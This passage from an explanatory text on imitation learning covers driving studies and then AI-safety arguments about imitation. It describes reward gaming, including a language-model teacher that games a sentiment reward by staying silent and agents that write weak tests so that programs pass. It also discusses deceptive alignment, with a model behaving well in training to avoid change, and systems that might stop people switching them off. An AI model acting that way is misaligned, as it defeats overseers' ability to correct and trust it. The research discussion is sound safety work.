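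A model of the dynamics helps even without a reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method for known dynamics that predicts which states and actions each candidate policy would produce, then selects the policy closest to the expert's recordings. The candidates needn't include the expert's policy. The method's loss depends on how closely the best candidate can match the expert and on an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. Because the method compares every candidate, it mainly shows how much a learner can infer from the recordings and the dynamics together.

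Most physical tasks have no exact rules. *Physical AI* gives the example of a camera image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain. Small errors in a model also compound. If a disturbance grows by 20% per step but the model predicts 15%, after 20 steps it will be 38 times its original size rather than the predicted 16. Replanning after every step limits the damage, but it can't help if an early action has already made the outcome unavoidable.

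When a planner relies on a poor model, considering more options can make it more dangerous. Suppose every possible delivery route takes at least 30 seconds, but for one candidate in 100 the model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut through a shelf and finish in 20 seconds. The planner always picks the route with the shortest predicted time, so it will choose a route through the shelf about 5% of the time if it considers 5 random candidates, and more than 99% of the time if it considers 500. The clone would have gone round the shelf, as the demonstrators did.

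Letting the clone propose the candidates reduces this risk, since it will seldom propose driving into a shelf. The planner then chooses among actions a competent person might have taken. This also excludes most of the unusual solutions a planner could find, which is sensible until the team has checked the model on the states those solutions lead to. For folding cloth or pouring liquids, where contact is hard to predict, a clone alone may well work better than a planner with a bad model.

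## A worked case: learning to drive from human driving

Driving has all three of the features that make behavioural cloning risky. A trip takes thousands of decisions, dangerous situations are rare, and nobody can undo a crash. But cars can record people's everyday driving, so demonstrations are more plentiful than for almost any other physical task. If enough recordings could make behavioural cloning safe, we would expect to see it in driving.

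### A clone in a simulated town

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested a clone in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the clone received one camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn right at the next junction". During recording, the researchers pushed the expert's steering off course at random moments and kept only its corrections, so the data contained recoveries.

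After training on ten hours of driving, the clone attempted 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. A run succeeded if the car arrived in time without a collision.

| Success rate (%) | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training town, familiar weather | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| New town, new weather | 90 | 56 | 24 |

The clone still followed the road well on new streets, but it did not react reliably to other road users even in the training town. In dense traffic there, 24% of runs ended with the car hitting a pedestrian and 18% with it hitting another vehicle. Some bad driving is also missing from the success rates, because running a red light didn't end a run unless a collision followed. On the training town's empty streets, 97% of runs succeeded, but 47% of the clone's traffic-light crossings were on red.

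Some cars stopped and never moved again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. This is the same causal confusion as braking only when the dashboard lamp is on. Codevilla and colleagues made the network estimate the car's speed from the image as a side task, which encouraged it to use what it saw on the road. On empty streets in the new town and new weather, success rose from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

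Training on ten times as much data, 100 hours of recordings, made this problem worse. Success on the same empty streets fell from 91% to 55%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%. All 100 hours came from one town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra data mostly repeated common situations, including waiting. More data did improve some results, such as the share of lights crossed on red in the training town, which fell from 47% to 27%.

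Chance also had a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different random seeds and found that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network pretrained on labelled photographs reduced this only to 38%. Two models trained on the same data failed in different ways, one by running into the cars ahead and the other by stopping too often. A developer who trains a single clone therefore can't tell whether its result comes from the method or the seed.

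### Inventing the mistakes good drivers don't make

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, a driverless-car company, trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving, or nearly 30 million examples. To make the network's task easier, they used a separate perception system to draw a map of the scene from above, with the route, the traffic lights and a box for each road user. The network only had to plan a path, which an ordinary controller followed.

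The plain clone did well in simple simulated tests of lane following, stop signs and red lights. But when it started off-centre on the approach to a bend, it failed to recover in all 20 tests. With a parked car at the roadside, it crashed about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind the car.

Bansal and colleagues therefore altered the recordings, much as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN. They moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees in the middle of a recorded path, then drew a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of these invented paths went off the road or through other vehicles. They kept those too, because they had added losses that penalise such events directly. The collision loss for one predicted moment is

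$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B(x,y)\,O(x,y),$$

where the sum runs over the W × H squares of the map, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a square, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. On ordinary recordings, this loss is close to zero as soon as the network roughly copies the driver, since good drivers don't hit things. It has something to teach only when the examples include collisions. To avoid teaching the network to copy the invented crashes, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

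The resulting policy recovered in all 20 off-centre tests and hit the parked car in only 10% of tests, some of which began at speeds too high for any driver to avoid it. Training on altered paths alone was enough only at lower speeds. The plain clone had the lower error on held-out human driving, so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked the policy that drove worse.

The improved policy also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues still considered it weaker than conventional motion planning, and they expected it to need practice in simulation to handle merging and other interactive manoeuvres. Twenty successes out of 20 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

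### Adding a reward for staying out of trouble

Four years later, another Waymo team combined cloning with that kind of practice. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the reward the policy collects when it drives in the simulator, with γ slightly discounting later rewards. The second is ordinary cloning on the recordings D, weighted by λ. The reward R is zero in normal driving and becomes negative when the car is within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. R only needs to penalise danger, because the recordings already show how people behave at a junction. In states that the recordings don't cover, the policy learns mainly from the reward.

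The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The policies below were trained on the riskiest tenth. MGAIL is a variant of GAIL that also uses the simulator's equations of motion.

| Runs with a collision or road departure (%) | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered, relative to the human |
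| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 55% less often than cloning and 38% less often than MGAIL. Over all segments, it failed only 23% less often than cloning, and MGAIL did better than both. The combined policy also covered 12% less distance than the human driver, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the policy much less safe.

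Training the clone on only the hardest tenth of the data helped nearly as much as the reward did. On the hardest 1%, that clone failed in 5.79% of runs, compared with 9.74% for one trained on all the data. Training on only the hardest 1% gave a failure rate of 7.66%, probably because too few examples of normal driving remained.

A failure rate of 2.81% per ten seconds means about one failure every six minutes, which would be intolerable on a road. But the test exaggerates the danger, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for the combined policy, another road user ran into the car after it departed from the recording.

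### Practising without a human teacher

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a learner using its own driving, without asking a person for corrections. They work at comma.ai, which makes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. They built two simulators from recorded driving. One uses estimated depths to redraw a camera image from a new position. The other is a *world model*, a network that generates the next image from earlier images and the car's movement.

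In both simulators, the learner drives and a second network, the teacher, supplies the right action. Unlike the learner, the teacher is given the position of the human's car a few seconds later in the recording. It plans a path to that position from wherever the learner has ended up. This works like DAgger, with the teacher network as the expert.

| | Plain clone | Redrawn images | World model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
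| Settles in the lane after an off-centre start | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The plain clone again had the lowest held-out error but drove the worst. The redrawn images have visual flaws that grow with distance from the original camera position, so a policy can use the flaws instead of the road to estimate how far off course it is. To counter this, Goff and colleagues limited the image network's output to about 700 bits of information.

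Both improved policies went into openpilot, where they steered while a conventional program controlled the speed. Over about two months, 500 drivers used the system for roughly half the distance they drove. This suggests they found it useful, but it doesn't measure safety.

The project *Lao Siji* (November 2026) retrains openpilot's model on human recordings, artificially displaced positions and the model's own rollouts. Some of those rollouts have no human path to copy, and their loss comes only from road edges, lanes and other road users.

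### How far more recordings go

The best evidence for scale comes from Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained Waymo models of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, then had them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. As training compute grew, failures fell steadily, following a power law. Held-out error also fell, which makes sense because the models differed only in scale.

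These policies added a small selection step to copying. Every tenth of a second, each one generated 128 possible plans and began the one most similar to the others, with an adjustment for progress. The fitted curve levels off at a number of failures that more computing would not remove. That number isn't a crash rate, because a scenario also counted as failed if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had.

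Results at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto were less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to four million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. Error on held-out recordings fell by about 12% with each doubling of the data. But in simulated driving, gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly.

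They had more success with targeted data. For two rare types of manoeuvre, they doubled the number of examples while keeping the total at two million. Error on those manoeuvres fell by 10% to 17%, so a few hundred or thousand well-chosen recordings helped about as much as doubling the whole data set does on average. Error was measured on recordings, so the drop doesn't prove that the car performed those manoeuvres more safely.

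The two studies are compatible. Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged the network along with the data, while Zheng and colleagues mainly added data and used only 100 scenarios in their simulated test. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study with up to 8,192 hours of recordings, also found that larger networks gained more from additional data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the Nvidia gains as roughly log-linear, both on recordings and in simulation. Each doubling of the data therefore gives roughly the same improvement, so going from 4,096 hours to 8,192 helped about as much as going from 16 to 32.

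Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the Nvidia data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%, which helps explain why progress is slow. Even the full set therefore has only about 250 hours of lane changes, and far less of anything dangerous.

Reinforcement learning keeps an advantage over cloning as the data grow. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared the two on increasing numbers of recorded scenes in the same simulator. Both improved, but reinforcement learning had much lower collision rates.

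### Learning with few recordings or none

Some developers have dropped demonstrations altogether and use *self-play*, in which copies of one policy share simulated roads and learn from rewards. Gigaflow, a large self-play system from 2025, averaged about 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller attempt intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Its policies negotiated intersections without collisions but ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. The last fault is unsurprising, since the other drivers in training were copies of the same policy.

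A little human driving data can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human data caused collisions in 28.9% of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations cut this to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps with no human data cut it to 5.8%, so more varied training helped more than the demonstrations did.

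Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, trains on both human driving and its cars' own driving. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its cars' driverless mileage now far exceeds that data. Waymo trains the driving model with reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate model, the critic, flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. Another system on board checks every planned path before the car follows it. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. It doesn't report how much each part contributes, so the safety record can't be credited to imitation or any other single method.

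### Two verdicts

A developer might want to clone human driving either to keep a car in its lane on a main road while a driver supervises, or to drive it through a city with nobody at the wheel.

| | Lane keeping with a supervising driver | Driverless city driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do errors grow? | Yes for a plain clone, but training on off-centre states can stop it | Yes, and other people react to them |
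| Do the data cover the learner's states? | Good drivers leave out recoveries, but software can add them | Ordinary streets yes, rare encounters no |
| Does the task need planning? | Hardly | Yes, at merges and junctions |
| What can one error cost? | Little, if the driver takes over in time | A life |
| Who catches the error? | The driver | Only another system on board |
| Verdict | Clone, with recovery examples | Use cloning as one part of a larger system |

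Goff and colleagues' off-centre test directly checks whether errors grow in lane keeping, and the plain clone failed 19 of 24 cases. The remedy takes little work here because the states missing from the demonstrations vary in only a few ways, mainly the car's position and angle, and a program can calculate the way back.

How serious an error is depends on how quickly the driver can respond. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.3 metres per second, it reaches the line after nearly three seconds, and a driver who reacts in one second has used up about a third of the margin. An abrupt turn of the wheel would not leave the driver that much time, so the system also needs a firm limit on how fast it can steer. The conclusion holds only while drivers keep watching, so the developer has to test whether they do as carefully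 as it tests the steering.

In the city, some of the missing states depend on how other people respond to the car, and no formula can give the right action for all of them. Simulated practice can reach these states if the simulated people react realistically.

The acceptable error rate is also far lower. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At an average of 25 km/h and ten decisions a second, that is one crash in about 36 million decisions. By the rule of three, a developer could show that a car matches this rate with about 74,000 crash-free kilometres. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death, more than the roughly 200 million miles Waymo had driven by August 2026.

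A good record with a supervising driver is weak evidence that a system can drive without one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in this claim because it competes with companies that take that route, but the reasoning is sound. When a supervising driver corrects the steering before anything goes wrong, nobody sees what the clone would have done next. A developer who hopes to remove the driver later should therefore log every intervention and replay the situation in a simulator without the driver's correction.

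## The safety case for staying close to imitation

The driving policies that did best were trained with a reward, and a reward covers only what its designers thought to include. The self-play policies meant for Tartu exploited theirs at stop lines. Researchers call this *reward gaming*, where a learner gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. A clone has no such score to game because it is trained only to match the expert.

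Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, would stay close to imitation even where it performs worse. They worry more about future systems that can plan years ahead than about cars. Such a system might discover that the surest way to keep its score high is to stop people from switching it off or changing how it is scored.

### A good imitator does what people do

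Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitators probably would not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so training an imitator pushes it away from that behaviour. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

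A commenter in an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence of what people would do with that ability. The commenter still expected imitators to be safe, but only because they would not be very powerful.

The objection is strongest for large groups of imitators. A single imitator working at human speed would share human limits, so history is a fair guide to how it would behave, but a million fast copies working together would have abilities that no demonstrator ever had. The objection weakens the claim about extinction less than the claim about control, since most people want their family and friends to live, however much power they have. It still matters whom the system imitates because, as another commenter pointed out, some extremists do want mass death.

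The argument also covers only extinction. An imitator of office workers would commit fraud about as often as they do, and a clone can still crash a car or delete the wrong files.

### When the imitation is imperfect

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause extinction. Three of these arguments are most relevant to a learner that copies people imperfectly.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model that copies their decisions will probably learn something like a planner, but not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a few months ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Gathering resources and resisting interference could help such a planner whatever its goal. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that mistakes in copying may be fairly harmless.

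Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the recordings has taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the recordings are already evidence against the unlimited planner. If a slightly different planner fits them better, a good learning algorithm will switch to it.

How convincing this is depends on what the demonstrations cover. Suppose the demonstrators are shop managers who plan to the end of each month. A manager who planned with no time limit would sometimes spend this month's profit on a warehouse that pays off in three years. If the recorded managers could have bought a warehouse and didn't, the data are evidence against the unlimited planner. If the recordings contain only daily orders for bread and milk, both kinds of planner would place the same orders, and the data can't distinguish them. A large share of everything people have written contains plenty of evidence about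 human limits. Data from one narrow task may not, though a model trained on it would also learn much less about how to gain power.

In an argument that Cohen and Hutter draw from a 2022 short story by Branwen, a language model comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and it continues the story. They reply that the model is imitating a human author, and no human author can write a plan for world domination that would work. This reply is good for a pure imitator but weaker for a model that has also been trained on the outcomes of its own attempts, because that model may be able to supply steps no author knows.

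In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with its own goal behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal once deployed. Their examples involved reinforcement learning, and they argued only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to an imitator. Such a model would need one part that predicts what a person would do and another part, the schemer, that decides whether to output the prediction. During training the schemer must always make the same decision, to output it, so it contributes nothing and training should gradually repurpose its weights.

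Cohen and Hutter say this casts grave doubt on the argument but does not conclusively refute it, because the answer depends on the network's architecture. For example, the case is more complicated if the two parts share weights. Training also changes a weight only to the extent that it affects the output, so a part whose decision never varies might disappear very slowly.

### When the learner cannot do what the person did

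Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers a learner that cannot copy its expert. In its example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but needs 10 seconds to do it. It can fail almost exactly as the person does.

| Robot's policy | Piles that stand | Chance of doing the same as the person | Divergence from the person |
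| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stack slowly | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Stack slowly half the time, fail half the time | 50% | 2.5% | infinite |
| Always fail | 0% | 5% | 3.0 |

The last column is the reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation also uses. It is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, such as stacking slowly. By both measures, the robot imitates best by failing every time. The usual cloning loss doesn't encourage slow stacking either, because it doesn't reward behaviour missing from the recordings.

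Imitation is attractive for safety mainly because the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do. Christiano concludes that a weak imitator offers no such guarantee, and that we wouldn't want one, since the right behaviour for a weak imitator is something the person never does. He suggests falling back on maximising either the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour, which again gives the robot a score it could game.

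For the blocks, a simpler remedy is to have the person demonstrate through the robot's own controls, at the robot's speed, so that the recordings contain slow successes. This works if the team knows what the robot can't do. It is harder with a language model that learns from expert mathematicians, because nobody knows in advance which of their arguments are beyond it. The model may then copy the style of a proof without the reasoning.

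### What pure imitation gives up

Even a perfect clone is only about as good as the expert it copies. Practice made a robot fold shirts more than twice as fast, and more copying would probably not have achieved this.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) applies this objection to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes agrees that AIs that imitate people are not ruthless by default. But he expects them never to get far beyond the human data they learn from, so developers who want an AI that can found new sciences will turn to systems that search for whatever actions achieve a goal. He considers those systems ruthless by default. If he is right, imitation is safe but won't prevent the danger, because developers will build the goal-directed systems anyway.

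Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the trade-off between competence and safety with numbers that he describes as somewhat made up. Before any training, a language model would write a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After imitating human text, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning from ratings raises this to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, imitation supplies about 156 of the 164 bits. The other eight, from reinforcement learning, turn a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. Byrnes suggests thinking of the last stage as making the model more competent but somewhat less safe, because it selects for whatever succeeds, including cheating.

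Others disagree about how much imitation limits a system's capability. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that studying a new subject for weeks changes a person's brain, while a trained clone has fixed weights and can only reread its notes. A critic replies that notes may be enough, since a model can write explanations suited to itself and build on them. Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that a faithful simulation of a human researcher would run faster as computers improved. Christiano suggests imitating a person who has AI assistants. These proposals add capability, but they also take the system further from anything an unaided person has done, which weakens Cohen and Hutter's appeal to history.

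### Choosing among the better human actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* is a compromise between copying people and maximising a score. It chooses at random from the best fraction q of human-like actions. Suppose a delivery firm wants a plan to cut costs and sets q to 0.1. The system draws 1,000 plans from an imitator of the firm's managers, ranks them by estimated savings and picks one of the top 100 at random.

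Discarding nine tenths of the plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before. Let D(a) be the probability that the imitator proposes plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) any harm that the savings estimate leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, then

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}\quad\text{and so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the imitator's plans skips brake inspections and causes 10 million dollars of damage. The hidden damage then averages 1,000 dollars per plan. With q = 0.1 the average is at most 10 times as much, or 10,000 dollars, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as much, or 100,000 dollars. A system that always takes the plan with the highest estimated savings might skip the inspections every time, causing 10 million dollars of damage with each plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary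 from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the same factors of 10 and 100.

The inequality limits benefits in the same way. If the imitator proposes a brilliant plan once in 10,000 tries, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 proposes it at most once in 1,000. In Byrnes's example, reinforcement learning made a correct proof 300 times as likely. A quantiliser would need a q of 1/300 or less to match that, which could also make rare harms 300 times as likely. The bound is relative to the imitator, not the managers, so a quantiliser can also multiply any harm that comes from the imitator's errors.

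On a long task, the system has to rank whole runs rather than single actions. If it picks from the better half of the actions at each of 20 steps, a particular run can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely, which makes the bound useless. Picking from the better half of whole runs keeps the factor at 2, but the result is only as good as a typical run from that half.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on how much *good* the score leaves out. Suppose 90% of the managers' plans have a hidden benefit worth 2, such as goodwill from customers, and the 10% with the highest estimated savings have a hidden cost of 18. These effects cancel, so copying the managers loses nothing on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 loses 18 every time. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only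 exact copying keeps any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers, in this case clones trained on only the highest-scoring human recordings, on three games whose score differed from the real goal. A simulated hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. In video pinball, the learner could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilisers came closer to the real goal than reinforcement learning did in all three games.

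The comparison with plain cloning was less favourable. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat the clone on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than the clone on the other two games. Lack of data may be one reason, since the best 1% of Carey's recordings is 38 of 3,835 runs for hopping but only about four of 380 for pinball. A project that filters its demonstrations this strictly needs to check coverage again afterwards.

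### Penalties for leaving the imitator

Developers of language models have more often used a penalty. They start from a model π₀ that imitates human text and train a new policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where x is a complete answer, r is its reward, KL is the reverse divergence from the block example and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is the imitator with its probabilities reweighted. For a general β, it is

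$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the imitator would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Protection against rare bad answers is much weaker. Suppose the imitator gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and a fault in the reward gives that answer 10 points more than any other. With β = 2, its probability rises to 1.5%. With β = 1, it rises to 69%. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would keep it at 0.1% or below.

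*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with the penalty, which measures distance from the imitator instead of from the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted operator would never press a certain button, but an imitator with limited data gives it a 1% chance. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitator perfectly and incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the operator is infinite.

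More data would reduce that 1%, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a careful imitator must always assign some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would never show. They consider an ideal predictor that includes every possible explanation of the recordings and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people will keep behaving as they have so far. Another is that they will do so until 1 January 2030 and then do whatever maximises the reward. Both fit recordings from before 2030 equally well. If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, the predictor gives it about a billionth of the weight of the first.

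On its own, the imitator would almost never act on the second explanation. But a reward-seeking agent can wait until 2030 and switch to that behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 21, the natural logarithm of a billion. Later actions add almost nothing to the penalty, because the predictor treats the agent's first actions as evidence that the second explanation was right. The slot-machine learner made the same mistake when it counted its own choices as an expert's. More data helps very little, because there will nearly always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

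### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation at either 10 or 20.

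With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then replied with nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Since each conversation had a fixed length of 256 tokens, empty turns left room for many more rewarded replies. The agent spent much of its budget early on establishing the silence, and continuing it used little more.

Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations and judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher 88.7% of the time against the agent with a budget of 20, and 84.7% of the time against the agent with a budget of 10. A budget of 10 lets the agent always do something that Mixtral does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations.

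Making the conversations longer without changing the total budget did not make the silences less frequent, and at the larger budget it made them more frequent. The average penalty per token had fallen, so a low average can hide a complete change in behaviour. Developers who use such a penalty should track the total over a whole run and have someone read the runs with the highest reward.

The only harm in this case was that the teacher was rude. The experiment used a few training runs and an older model as judge, and it doesn't confirm the theorem, which is about an ideal predictor. But the agent did game its reward despite a fairly tight limit on how far it could move from an imitator.

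Cohen and colleagues propose measuring an agent's distance from the cautious imitator that asks for help when its models disagree. Under that method's assumptions, an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. However, they had no practical way to train such an imitator.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making an agent optimise less strongly is worth the lost performance, because this restricts all of the agent's planning, harmless or not. It also describes a narrower limit, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon and an overseer's approval guides the agent instead. For example, a software agent might write tests for a program and later write the program itself. If it earns a reward when the program passes, it can learn to write tests so weak that any program would pass. With the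 shorter horizon, the later pass no longer reinforces the weak tests. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this approach can prevent such multi-step reward gaming in language-model agents. However, the agent can learn a long-range strategy only if the overseer recognises its value in advance.
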